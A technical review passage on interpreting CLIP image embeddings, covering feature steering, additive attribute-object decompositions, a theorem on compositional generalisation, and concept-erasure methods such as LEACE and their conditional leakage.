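How well a label fits a feature only weakly predicts the feature's effect. Of the features with a well-fitting label, 49% produced the labelled concept when raised, compared with 41% of the rest. If label fit and effect were unrelated, 17% of features would score well on both, close to the actual 19%. Raising one feature labelled "bread" made LLaVA answer "bread", but raising one labelled "chocolate syrup" made it answer "cookie".

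The exact shares of good and bad features depend on the cut-offs, and using an average as the cut-off is arbitrary. The test measures effects on LLaVA's answers rather than on CLIP's own score. It also uses a white image, which contains no object, so it can't show whether raising a "red" feature would turn a car red or replace the car.

For CLIP's own score, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, show why a feature's direction alone doesn't determine its effect. They edited the class token after the last layer and estimated how much each feature contributes to the match between an image and a caption. If a bias term in the rescaling step is small, the contribution is approximately

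contribution ≈ c · [cos(v, t) − y · cos(v, x)]

Here v is the feature's direction after projection into the embedding space, t is the caption's vector, x is the image's embedding and y is the cosine similarity between t and x. The factor c grows with the feature's activation. The first term measures how well the feature matches the caption. The second is subtracted because a feature only helps if it turns the embedding towards the caption. If y = 0.25 and cos(v, x) = 0.6, the second term is 0.15. A feature with a similarity of 0.1 to the caption then contributes a negative amount, so removing it would raise the caption's score even though the feature points slightly towards the caption.

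Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimate on 5,000 ImageNet images by setting features to zero in order of estimated contribution. CLIP's score fell faster than when they ordered the features by similarity to the caption alone. They also found more than 220 cases in which CLIP relied on an unexpected feature, for example because "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

One case study by Dreyer and colleagues uses a CLIP model for skin lesions with a linear classifier on top. The classifier treated a red hue as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma, and reddening the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas by 20.6 points. They then trained a new classifier while adding random amounts of the "red hue" direction to the embeddings, and the drop in accuracy shrank to 5.1 points. A downstream classifier can therefore learn to ignore one colour direction, but this does not change CLIP's activations.

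If labels based on activation are unreliable, one can choose features with their effect in mind. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, trained a linear map from a model's activations into CLIP's embedding space, so that each activation landed near both the input image and the name of the class the model predicted. For every ImageNet class, they used the map to pick five neurons or five features, then doubled them or set them to zero. In the Base version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches, which started at 61.12%, accuracy changed as follows:

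| What they edited at layer 10 | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the largest activations | −8.05 points | −23.30 points |
| Neurons picked with MICLIP | +1.10 points | −1.50 points |
| Features picked with MICLIP | +5.88 points | −17.70 points |

Removing the most active neurons greatly reduces accuracy, but strengthening them also reduces it, so they don't simply stand for the class. Features behaved more as expected from their labels. On a dataset of textures, which are closer to attributes than ImageNet's classes are, editing features had smaller effects, at +2.00 and −4.98 points from a starting accuracy of 44.80%. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether strengthening a texture changes which object CLIP recognises.

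Labels can mislead even about what activates a feature, because attention means a feature may be active at one patch in response to something at another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this in the Large version of CLIP by adding patches to a blank image one by one. Adding them in order of their estimated influence on the feature restored its activation much faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active.

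*Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports edits whose effects match the features' labels more closely, in a CLIP model trained from the start to have sparse features. Zeroing the features for an image's true class and raising those for another class shifted a generative model's description of the image from the first class towards the second. These edits replace one object with another, and the result doesn't apply to CLIP as released.

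Results from language models are mixed. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified features labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which produced a contemplative tone in one model and a collective "we" in another. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports much better control after the researchers changed how they chose labels, so some features that seem to fail may be poorly labelled.

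Two recent proposals would make such tests more informative about attributes and objects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which studies small artificial networks, divides the drop in the targeted property by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the edit changed the other properties, on average, about as much as its target. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines whether editing the same feature has comparable effects in different contexts. For a "red" feature in CLIP, this would mean removing it from the activations for images of cars, cubes and roses, and checking each time that the colour captions change but the object captions don't.

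## Splitting the final embedding into an attribute part and an object part

With labelled images, there is a more direct way than sparse features to look for a colour part and an object part in the final embedding, which is to assume that the two simply add. On this additive hypothesis, the embedding of a red car is roughly

z(red, car) ≈ m + u(red) + u(car)

Here m is the mean embedding over all images, u(red) is the same vector for every red thing, and u(car) is the same vector for every car. If the hypothesis held exactly, 16 colour vectors, 16 shape vectors and the mean would reproduce the embeddings of all 256 combinations. Subtracting u(red) and adding u(blue) would turn the embedding of a red car into that of a blue car.

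### Estimating the parts from a grid

Suppose four images have these embeddings:

| | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (5, 4, 1) | (5, 2, −1) |
| Blue | (1, 4, −1) | (1, 2, 1) |

1. Average all four embeddings. This gives m = (3, 3, 0).
2. Average the two red ones, (5, 3, 0), and subtract m. This gives u(red) = (2, 0, 0). In the same way, u(blue) = (−2, 0, 0), u(car) = (0, 1, 0) and u(bus) = (0, −1, 0).
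3. Add the parts for the red car back together. The sum is (5, 4, 0), but the real embedding is (5, 4, 1), so the leftover is (0, 0, 1).
4. Compare the leftovers with the total spread around the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖leftover‖² / Σ ‖z − m‖²

Each leftover has a squared length of 1, and each embedding lies at a squared distance of 6 from the mean, so R² = 1 − 4/24 = 0.83. An R² of 1 would mean perfect additivity.

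Replacing the red car's colour part with the blue one gives (1, 4, 1), while the real blue car is (1, 4, −1). The edit keeps the red car's leftover, which has the wrong sign for a blue car, like the interaction term in the introduction's four-unit code. If each caption's vector points the same way as the embedding of its image, the edited embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "blue car" and 0.96 with "blue bus". It therefore matches the wrong object better, even though the additive fit explains 83% of the variance. Building a blue car from the parts alone gives (1, 4, 0), which does match "blue car" best. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee a good edit, and composing a vector from parts is an easier test than editing the embedding of a real image.

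R² also needs a baseline. With n colours and n objects, a code with a separate unit for each combination gives an R² of 2/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two colours and two objects and 0.12 for sixteen of each. Any code will therefore look fairly additive on a small grid.

### Subspaces for nouns and adjectives

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the two parts with word lists instead of a grid of images. Nouns mostly name objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance, so they encoded 112,219 nouns and 18,021 adjectives from the WordNet database with CLIP's text encoder, along with verbs and adverbs. For the nouns, they chose the k directions (the columns of a matrix W) that maximise

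(1 − λ) ‖WᵀX_noun‖² − λ Σ ‖WᵀX_other‖²

The columns of X_noun are the encoded nouns, and the sum runs over the other three parts of speech. The objective rewards directions along which nouns have large components and penalises those along which other words do too. Oldfield and colleagues set λ to ½. Because the columns of W have to be perpendicular and of length one, no gradual training is necessary. The solution is the k leading eigenvectors of

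C = (1 − λ) X_noun X_nounᵀ − λ Σ X_other X_otherᵀ

The adjective subspace comes from the same formula with the roles exchanged.

CLIP compares embeddings only by direction, so they in effect lie on a sphere, and projecting them onto a flat subspace generally moves them off it. The researchers therefore mapped the embeddings onto the flat space that touches the sphere at their mean, chose the subspace and projected onto it there, and mapped the result back. With the noun subspace, the Base model with 32-pixel patches reached 57.8% on ImageNet with this mapping and 39.4% without it.

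They tested the separation on text by measuring how much of each word's vector lies in each subspace. Nouns had large components in the noun subspace and other words had small ones, and this difference was clearer than with two simpler methods. The result shows that the subspaces sort words, but it doesn't show that they split the embedding of a picture.

For images, Oldfield and colleagues projected each embedding onto the noun subspace and classified it as usual. Accuracy rose on 14 of 15 datasets, with a median gain of 1 percentage point across all 15. But the noun subspace had 500 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, so the projection removed only about a dozen directions, and most information about colour could easily have survived. The largest gain, from 37.8% to 44.7%, came on a set of faces labelled by expression, and expressions aren't really objects. Accuracy on class names also doesn't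 measure whether the projected embedding still matches colour captions. The researchers also used the subspaces to remove artists' styles from text prompts for an image generator (see "Erasing an attribute and checking what remains").

### Composing embeddings from labelled photographs

Researchers first applied grid averages to text embeddings. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's text embedding of a composite phrase is close to a sum of vectors, one for each component of the phrase. They called these vectors ideal words. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to images in *Not Only Text*.

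Images pose two problems that phrases don't. A photograph of a red car also shows a road and perhaps a driver, and for some pairs, such as a blue dog, there may be no photographs at all. Berasi and colleagues deal with both as follows, using the Large version of CLIP:

1. Flatten the sphere around the mean embedding, as Oldfield and colleagues did.
2. For each attribute-object pair that has photographs, take a weighted average of their embeddings. Photographs that CLIP itself matches more closely to the pair's caption get more weight.
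3. Average over all available pairs with the same attribute to get the attribute part, and over all available pairs with the same object to get the object part.
4. Add one attribute part and one object part, and map the sum back to the sphere.

This yields a vector for every pair, including those without photographs. The researchers then classified test images by comparing them with these composed vectors instead of captions. They used UT-Zappos, which contains photographs of shoes on white backgrounds, and MIT-States, which has more varied photographs with labels such as "rusty bucket".

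| Dataset | Image compared with | Attribute | Object | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Zappos | Captions | 24.1% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| UT-Zappos | Composed vectors | 36.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| MIT-States | Captions | 33.0% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| MIT-States | Composed vectors | 28.1% | 45.3% | 36.1% |

The comparison favours the composed vectors because they come from labelled training images in the same dataset, while the captions don't. This may explain part of the gain on shoes. On MIT-States the composed vectors did worse than the captions despite this advantage, but their 36% accuracy on unseen pairs still means the sums carry a good deal of information about combinations left out of the averages.

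MIT-States also has little data to average, with 30,338 training images for 28,175 possible pairs. Missing pairs distort the parts even when the code is perfectly additive. If we drop the third number from the grid above, each remaining entry is an exact sum of its parts. If we then delete the blue bus, the blue part comes from the blue car alone and is (−2.67, 0.67). Its second number should be zero, but it now includes some of the car part. Composing a blue bus from these parts gives (2.33, 2.67) instead of (1, 2). Fitting all the parts together by least squares would recover (1, 2) exactly.

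This kind of contamination appears when Berasi and colleagues use an image generator to turn composed vectors into pictures. Their part for "boat" seems to contain water, and adding "tiger" to "horse" gives something close to a zebra. In the more successful examples, increasing the multiplier on the "burnt" part from 0 to 2.5 makes a pizza look more and more burnt. However, a generator can hide errors in an embedding.

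The researchers conclude that plain sums, without the flattening step, are not enough for image embeddings. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) builds on their method by comparing a test image with the attribute part and the object part separately instead of with their sum.

### Red badgers and straw bathtubs

If CLIP represents attributes and objects separately, it should cope with pairs that it has never seen. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (2024), built a dataset called ImageNet-AO to test this. They combined 1,000 object names from ImageNet with 140 adjectives and had an image generator draw all 140,000 pairs. Then they filtered the pictures in three steps:

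1. People checked that each picture showed both the object and the attribute.
2. The researchers searched the captions of four public collections of training data and dropped any pair whose two words occurred together in a caption, even if the adjective described something else.
3. They searched the same collections for similar images and dropped pictures that had a close match.

About 60,000 pictures of 21,000 pairs remained, including a red badger, a paper cauldron and a straw bathtub. OpenAI never released the data it trained CLIP on, so even after filtering, some of these pairs may have been in the original model's training data.

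For each picture, a model had to pick the right attribute-object pair out of all 21,000. The Large version of OpenAI's CLIP was right for 52.3% of the pictures, and a version of the same size trained on the public LAION data was right for 64.6%. A small convolutional CLIP trained on the YFCC collection was right for only 12.2%. The better models can evidently recognise many pairs that are rare or absent in training.

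Abbasi and colleagues then compared these accuracies with several measures of disentanglement. Most test whether each coordinate of the embedding carries information about only the attribute or only the object. More accurate models tended to score higher on these measures, and text embeddings scored higher than image embeddings.

More or better training data may explain both results, as it may explain the correlation that Lepori and colleagues found. Measures based on single coordinates also miss separation along other directions, as with the rotated hidden units in the introduction. Another measure counts how many directions the embeddings of all the pairs occupy, relative to the number of dimensions in the embedding, and better models occupied fewer. But if each embedding is the sum of one of 140 attribute vectors and one of 1,000 object vectors, the sums can span up to 1,139 directions.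 That is more than the number of dimensions in a Base or Large embedding, so additivity doesn't explain why better models use fewer.

The researchers suspect that the separation starts on the text side, where words are already discrete units, and that contrastive training passes it on to the images. They argue that this training raises the mutual information between image and text vectors, which would push each part of the image vector to depend on its own part of the text. The argument is incomplete because any reversible recoding of the image vector leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a code with a separate slot for each attribute-object pair could carry as much information as an additive one.

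### The objection to isolated words

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, object to how Abbasi and colleagues find the attribute and object components. As they describe it, the method encodes adjectives and nouns in isolation, or generated images of isolated attributes and objects, and takes the results as the components. This assumes what the method is supposed to establish, because the vector for "purple" on its own is the right thing to look for in the embedding of "purple lemon" only if that embedding is a sum of the vectors for "purple" and "lemon".

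The vector for "lemon" may well contain yellow, since lemons are nearly always yellow. Adding the vector for "purple" would then describe something both yellow and purple. The same objection applies to the word lists of Oldfield and colleagues. Averaging over every combination of colour and object avoids this problem, because lemons then appear in every colour and the colours cancel out of the lemon part. Anything in an embedding that the sum of the attribute and object parts doesn't capture remains in the residual, where it can be seen.

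### A theorem on what generalisation requires

Uselis and colleagues also turn the question round. They ask what embeddings must look like if a linear readout is to work on combinations outside its training set. Their setting has k properties with two values each, a fixed encoder, and one embedding for each combination. The readout consists of one linear classifier per property, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Three conditions have to hold:

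- Divisibility: for every combination of answers, some point in the embedding space produces it.
- Transferability: after training on any allowed set of combinations, the readout is correct on all combinations.
- Stability: the readout gives the same probabilities at every point, whichever allowed set it trained on.

The allowed sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, or all sets made of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single property. For colour and shape, k is 2, and both rules allow any three of the four objects.

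Under these assumptions every embedding must be an exact sum of one vector per property value. The step from blue to red must also be perpendicular to the step from sphere to cube. With two properties, the proof runs like this:

1. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Scale its scores so that the nearest red example gets +1 and the nearest blue one −1.
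2. Train the colour classifier on the red cube, the red sphere and the blue cube. The blue cube is the only blue example, so it is the nearest one and scores exactly −1. By stability, every set of three objects yields the same classifier, and each object is the only one of its colour in some set. Both red objects therefore score +1 and both blue ones −1. The same reasoning gives both cubes a shape score of +1 and both spheres −1.
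3. A max-margin classifier's weight vector points along the shortest line between the two classes. From the blue cube, this line ends at the red cube or somewhere on the way to the red sphere, say a fraction λ of the way. If the red cube is the only red example, the line runs to it from a point a fraction γ of the way from the blue cube to the blue sphere.
4. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the two lines have the same direction and length and must change the shape score by the same amount. The first changes it by −2λ and the second by +2γ. Neither fraction can be negative, so both are zero.
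5. The line thus goes straight from the blue cube to the red cube. By the same argument an identical line goes from the blue sphere to the red sphere, so the step from blue to red doesn't depend on shape. This is additivity.
6. Changing the shape leaves the colour score as it was, so the shape step is perpendicular to the colour classifier's weights, and these point along the colour step.

The four-unit code from the introduction shows how a classifier can fail without additivity. A max-margin colour classifier trained on the red cube, red sphere and blue cube gives the unseen blue sphere a score of +⅓ and so misclassifies it as red.

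The converse also holds in this setting. Exact sums with perpendicular steps are sufficient for the three conditions.

The theorem's implications for CLIP depend on how closely CLIP meets its conditions. Stability is a very demanding condition, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. They also retrain only the readout, whereas CLIP's encoder was trained once, on one dataset. Most importantly, the conclusion applies to models that generalise perfectly. CLIP makes mistakes on unusual combinations, and the theorem gives no bound on how far from additive such a model may be.

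### How additive the image embeddings are

Uselis and colleagues therefore measured additivity in released versions of CLIP and related models, including SigLIP and DINO. Their datasets included one of computer-generated animals, one of simple two-dimensional shapes, and one of objects moved by a robot arm, each varying several properties. They trained a linear probe for each property and kept only the part of the embedding in the span of the probes' weights. They rescaled this part so that a few strong directions couldn't dominate, estimated the components by averaging as in the grid above, and computed R².

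The trained models' R² scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, above the random baseline on every dataset. The baselines ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 depending on the dataset. The sum of an attribute part and an object part therefore explains roughly half of the variation in the part of the embedding that the probe can read, though some of that would be explained for any code. In the worked example, replacing a colour failed at an R² of 0.83. Whether an edit fails at 0.5 depends on the direction of the unexplained remainder, since a remainder perpendicular to all the caption embeddings would do little harm.

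Changes to different properties move the embedding in approximately perpendicular directions. Uselis and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 between these movements, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Between movements within one property, such as changing one colour to another for different shapes, the average was about 0.54. A similarity of 1 would mean that changing the colour moves the embedding in the same direction for every object, and 0.54 is far below that.

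Models that were more additive also generalised better. The researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three datasets, accuracy was higher where R² was higher. The researchers also used these probes to define the part of the embedding on which they computed R², so accuracy and R² aren't fully independent. But the pattern also appeared on the animals and on ImageNet-AO when they used CLIP's text vectors as the probes.

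### Changing a part instead of fitting it

R² and the disentanglement scores measure how embeddings are arranged, and composed vectors are used in place of captions. None of these tests involves altering an image's embedding and checking CLIP's answer. Some of the same researchers did make such edits, but with weaker controls than Lepori and colleagues used for their swaps.

Abbasi and colleagues took 200 pictures from ImageNet-AO, added the text vector of a new adjective to each image embedding, and searched for the picture closest to the result. A search counted as a success only if that picture showed both the original object and the new attribute, so the test measures cause and isolation together. OpenAI's Large model succeeded in 22.4% of cases, and the best model, trained on DataComp, succeeded in 36.2%. The edit adds the new attribute without subtracting the old one, and it uses the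 vector of a single word, so a miss could come from the edit as easily as from the embedding.

They also replaced part of an embedding. They took two pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes that differed only in the object's colour, and ranked the embedding coordinates by how much a classifier relied on them to detect object colour. Then they exchanged the top-ranked coordinates between the two embeddings until CLIP matched the altered embedding to the caption with the other colour.

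| Model | Accuracy on unusual pairs | Coordinates exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, Large | 64.6% | 40 |
| LAION, Base (32-pixel patches) | 61.1% | 90 |
| OpenAI, Large | 52.3% | 5 |
| OpenAI, Base (32-pixel patches) | 47.1% | 30 |
| YFCC, convolutional | 12.2% | 250 |

CLIP's choice between colour captions can depend on very few numbers, since exchanging only five of 768 coordinates was enough to change it. Among models trained on the same data, the more accurate ones needed fewer exchanges. Abbasi and colleagues read the table as evidence that this holds in general, but OpenAI's Large model needed far fewer exchanges than the more accurate LAION model.

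The two scenes also share a shape, so the test can't show that colour is separable from shape, for the reason given in the introduction.

In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) write an image embedding as a sum of components, one per labelled concept. Each component is a combination of learned directions with no negative coefficients, and it is zero if its concept is absent from the image. Keeping only the "animal" component of a query improved searches for similar animals, even for finer distinctions than those in the training labels. Li and colleagues also subtract components and recombine them across images, but they show these edits only through examples of retrieved and generated pictures. Their concepts are mostly kinds of object and scene, so the edits replace one object with another and do not test whether an object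 can keep its identity while its colour changes.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) applies the additive hypothesis both to scenes, as sums of objects, and to objects, as sums of properties. For CLIP's embeddings of images with two objects, sums of object components reach an R² between 0.75 and 0.84, and adding or subtracting these components can edit one object in the scene. But if each object component were exactly a sum of property components, the total would be the same whichever colour belonged to whichever shape (see "Images with several objects").

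## Erasing an attribute and checking what remains

If an embedding had a colour part that was added to the rest, deleting that part would remove the information about colour and leave the information about the object intact. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) named this kind of experiment in *Amnesic Probing*. They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, it should do worse without that property. Lovering and Pavlick's causality test applied this reasoning to images.

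Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and grammatical properties such as part of speech. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the activations contain the property.
2. Remove the property, and keep going until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
3. Let the model finish, and measure how well it predicts words.
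4. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage, the drop in step 3 is no evidence that the model used the property.
5. Give the model the correct labels as extra input and retrain only what follows. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the drop. If it doesn't, the removal also destroyed something else.

A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

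They also found that probes can detect a property again in later layers after it has been removed. After they removed part-of-speech information at any of the first seven layers, new probes on the later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. Erasing colour halfway through CLIP's encoder might likewise fail to keep it out of the final embedding.

### Three removal methods and their guarantees

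Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method by Ravfogel and colleagues that Lovering and Pavlick used, removes each vector's component along the weight vector w of a trained classifier. For an attribute with two values, mean projection uses the same formula, but w is the difference between the average red vector and the average blue one:

w = μ_red − μ_blue

In the experiments on gender in word vectors described earlier, INLP took 10 to 15 rounds and mean projection took one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* attributes the difference to INLP's classifier, which bases its boundary on the nearest points and largely ignores the rest of each class. Classifiers also learn features that are only correlated with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that this happens even in a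 setting designed to favour the probe.

Mean projection makes the average red and blue vectors equal. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives every image the same score. Equal averages are sufficient because, with the usual convex losses, replacing each colour's scores with their mean never raises the expected loss. That mean is the score of the colour's average vector, so if both colours have the same average vector, the replacement gives every image the same score.

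The guarantee holds for the vectors used to compute the averages, but only approximately for new ones. Outliers can also pull an average away from most of the vectors in its class.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) gives the same guarantee while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. Let s be the difference between the two averages, m the mean of all vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. For a two-valued attribute, LEACE amounts to

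h_new = h − [s · Σ⁻¹(h − m) / s · Σ⁻¹s] s

Both methods move each vector along s, but by different amounts. Mean projection removes the vector's whole component along s, including variation unrelated to colour. LEACE moves the vector in proportion to the best linear estimate of its colour, so it keeps more of the unrelated variation.

### How much the removal itself damages

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study with all three methods. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. Afterwards its accuracy was:

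| Property removed | INLP | As many random directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 labels) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, fine (45 labels) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse (12 labels) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

All three methods reduced a linear probe's accuracy to about that of guessing the most common label, so INLP did far more damage for about the same removal. INLP used 240 to 779 projections, while the other methods removed 12 to 45 directions. Removing that few directions at random left accuracy above 93%, which suggests that the drops after mean projection and LEACE came from removing the grammatical information or something correlated with it. For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than its random control, which makes its drop impossible to interpret. In the original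 study, the random control for fine part of speech left accuracy at 56%, so the conclusion from INLP can vary between runs.

The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

These results come from a language model, so the sizes of the drops don't carry over to CLIP, but the problem of interpreting them does. Suppose a researcher uses ten rounds of INLP to erase 16 colours from the 512-number embedding of a Base model. Each round can remove up to 16 directions, for a total of up to 160. CLIP might then confuse cars with buses even if it had kept colour and object perfectly separate. A drop in object recognition is evidence of entanglement only if it clearly exceeds the drop from removing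 the same number of random directions. Mean projection would remove only 15 directions, so it would cause much less of this unrelated damage.

### Correlated attributes

Even a precise method can damage a second attribute if that attribute tends to occur with the erased one in the data. The additive code from the introduction, for example, has colour in one unit and shape in the other. Suppose that 80% of red things are cubes and 80% of blue things are spheres.

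| Object | Share of images | Before (colour, shape) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| Blue cube | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| Red sphere | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| Blue sphere | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

The code keeps colour and shape in separate units, so setting the colour unit to zero would leave shape untouched. But the average red vector is (1, 0.6) and the average blue one is (−1, −0.6), so the line between them runs partly along the shape unit. LEACE therefore sets the colour unit to zero and also turns the shape unit into shape − 0.6 · colour. This shrinks the gap in the shape unit between red cubes and blue spheres, which make up 80% of the images, from 2 to 0.8. With some noise in the vectors, a shape classifier would start to confuse them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model entangles colour with shape.

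*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a different eraser would not avoid this. Cubes are mostly red, so a linear score that depends on shape alone is higher on average for red images than for blue ones. Linear guardedness rules out any such difference. A linear shape score can therefore survive only if it also depends on colour, as shape − 0.6 · colour does.

The table also shows that colour information is still present. Among cubes, the remaining number is 0.4 for red and 1.6 for blue, so anyone who knows that an image shows a cube can tell its colour from this number.

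### Conditional leakage in CLIP and three other encoders

He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. Let Z be the erased attribute, W the attribute to keep, and E′ the edited vector. There is conditional leakage if E′ and Z are statistically dependent among images with the same value of W, that is, if

P(E′ | W, Z) ≠ P(E′ | W)

The definition leaves out what someone can infer from W alone. In the example, someone who knows only that the image shows a cube can guess "red" and be right 80% of the time.

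Conditional leakage can occur even without a correlation. In the four-unit code, with all four objects equally common, removing the colour direction turns the red cube into (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the blue cube into (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25). The first unit minus the third is then 0.5 for red cubes and −0.5 for blue ones. CLIP makes this kind of comparison when it chooses between "red cube" and "blue cube". The signs are reversed for spheres, so the two colours have equal averages over all images. Linear guardedness over the whole dataset therefore doesn't stop CLIP from naming the colour.

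He and colleagues measured conditional leakage in CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They tested CLIP's Base model with 32-pixel patches, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, all without fine-tuning. For CLIP, they used the class token after the last layer, just before the linear map that produces the embedding. They are concerned with privacy, so they call a classifier trained to recover Z an attacker. They trained the attackers on edited vectors from some people and tested them on edited vectors from others, and none of these people appeared in the data used to fit LEACE.

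Their measure is based on AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For conditional AUROC, they compute this separately for each value of W and take a weighted average:

AUROC_cond = v₀ · AUROC(W = 0) + v₁ · AUROC(W = 1)

The weights v₀ and v₁ are proportional to the number of pairs (one image with Z, one without) in each group. The attacker also receives the value of W.

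| Encoder | Conditional AUROC after LEACE | Share of the original leakage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5% |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3% |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5% |

He and colleagues computed these scores with either a linear classifier or a small neural network, whichever attacker did better on validation data. They also tested both attackers without giving them W. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new people, the linear attacker scored between 0.538 and 0.554 depending on the encoder, and the neural network between 0.863 and 0.903. A researcher who checked only with a linear probe would have concluded that the attribute was gone, although the neural network could still detect it in most cases.

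*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports the same result for gender in word vectors, which a non-linear classifier still recovered with 82% accuracy after mean projection and 85% after INLP. The same caution applies to Oldfield and colleagues' removal of artists' styles from text prompts, because a picture without the style would show only that the image generator no longer used that information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose, so a general remedy is unlikely.

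How much the remaining information matters to CLIP depends on where the edit is made. After the last layer, only a linear map and a division by length separate the class token from the score, so a caption can use little beyond what a linear classifier could read. The relevant figure there is closer to the linear attacker's conditional AUROC given W, which for CLIP was 0.579, and 0.619 for the most strongly correlated third of the pairs. Both are well below 0.900 but above chance. An edit at an earlier layer is followed by non-linear layers, which could turn hidden information back into a form that captions can use.

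### Predicting the loss from the correlation

He and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could still recognise W, the attribute that was supposed to survive. They expressed the correlation as

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

The correlation between the two attributes ranged in size from 0 to 0.684 and was strongest for smiling and high cheekbones. Because AUROC compares pairs of images, the loss can be split between image pairs with the same value of Z and those with different values. Pairs with different values accounted for 76% to 80% of the loss. They lowered AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and by 0.031 to 0.039 for the most correlated third of attribute pairs. For the least correlated third, they accounted for less than half of a much smaller loss. With a neural network, they lowered AUROC by an average of at most 0.004, even for strongly correlated attributes,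 so most of the information about W remained in non-linear form.

The correlation explains this pattern. In the simplest case, where W is equally easy to recognise with and without Z, let Δ be the gap in score between images with and without W. If β is positive, erasure changes the gap to

(1 − β) Δ for pairs that follow the correlation, and (1 + β) Δ for pairs that go against it

In the example with cubes and spheres, β is 0.6 and Δ is 2, which gives the gaps of 0.8 and 3.2 in the table. Before erasing anything, He and colleagues used a more general version of this rule to predict the loss on pairs that differ in Z. On average, the predictions were within about 0.003 of the measured loss. They are based on the assumption that erasure does no harm to pairs that share the same Z, as one would expect if the two attributes were separable. Correlation alone would therefore produce most of the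 loss. The remaining fifth or so could come from entanglement or from errors in estimating the direction to erase.

Another check is to erase Z separately within each value of W, a method He et al. call task-conditional LEACE. In the example, it would turn every cube into (0.6, 1) and every sphere into (−0.6, −1), so that shape stays intact and colour can only be guessed from shape. They tested it on chest X-rays with RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on such images. They aimed to keep information about whether the patient had a collapsed lung and erase information about whether there was a chest tube, a common treatment for it (β ≈ 0.77).

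| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a collapsed lung, linear classifier (AUROC) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Recovering the chest tube (conditional AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Task-conditional LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE did but caused only a quarter of the drop in performance, so most of LEACE's drop came from the correlation between the tube and the disease. The LEACE result alone would suggest that the encoder can't represent the disease without the tube. On CelebA, task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss on pairs that differ in Z for the most correlated attributes, but the improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

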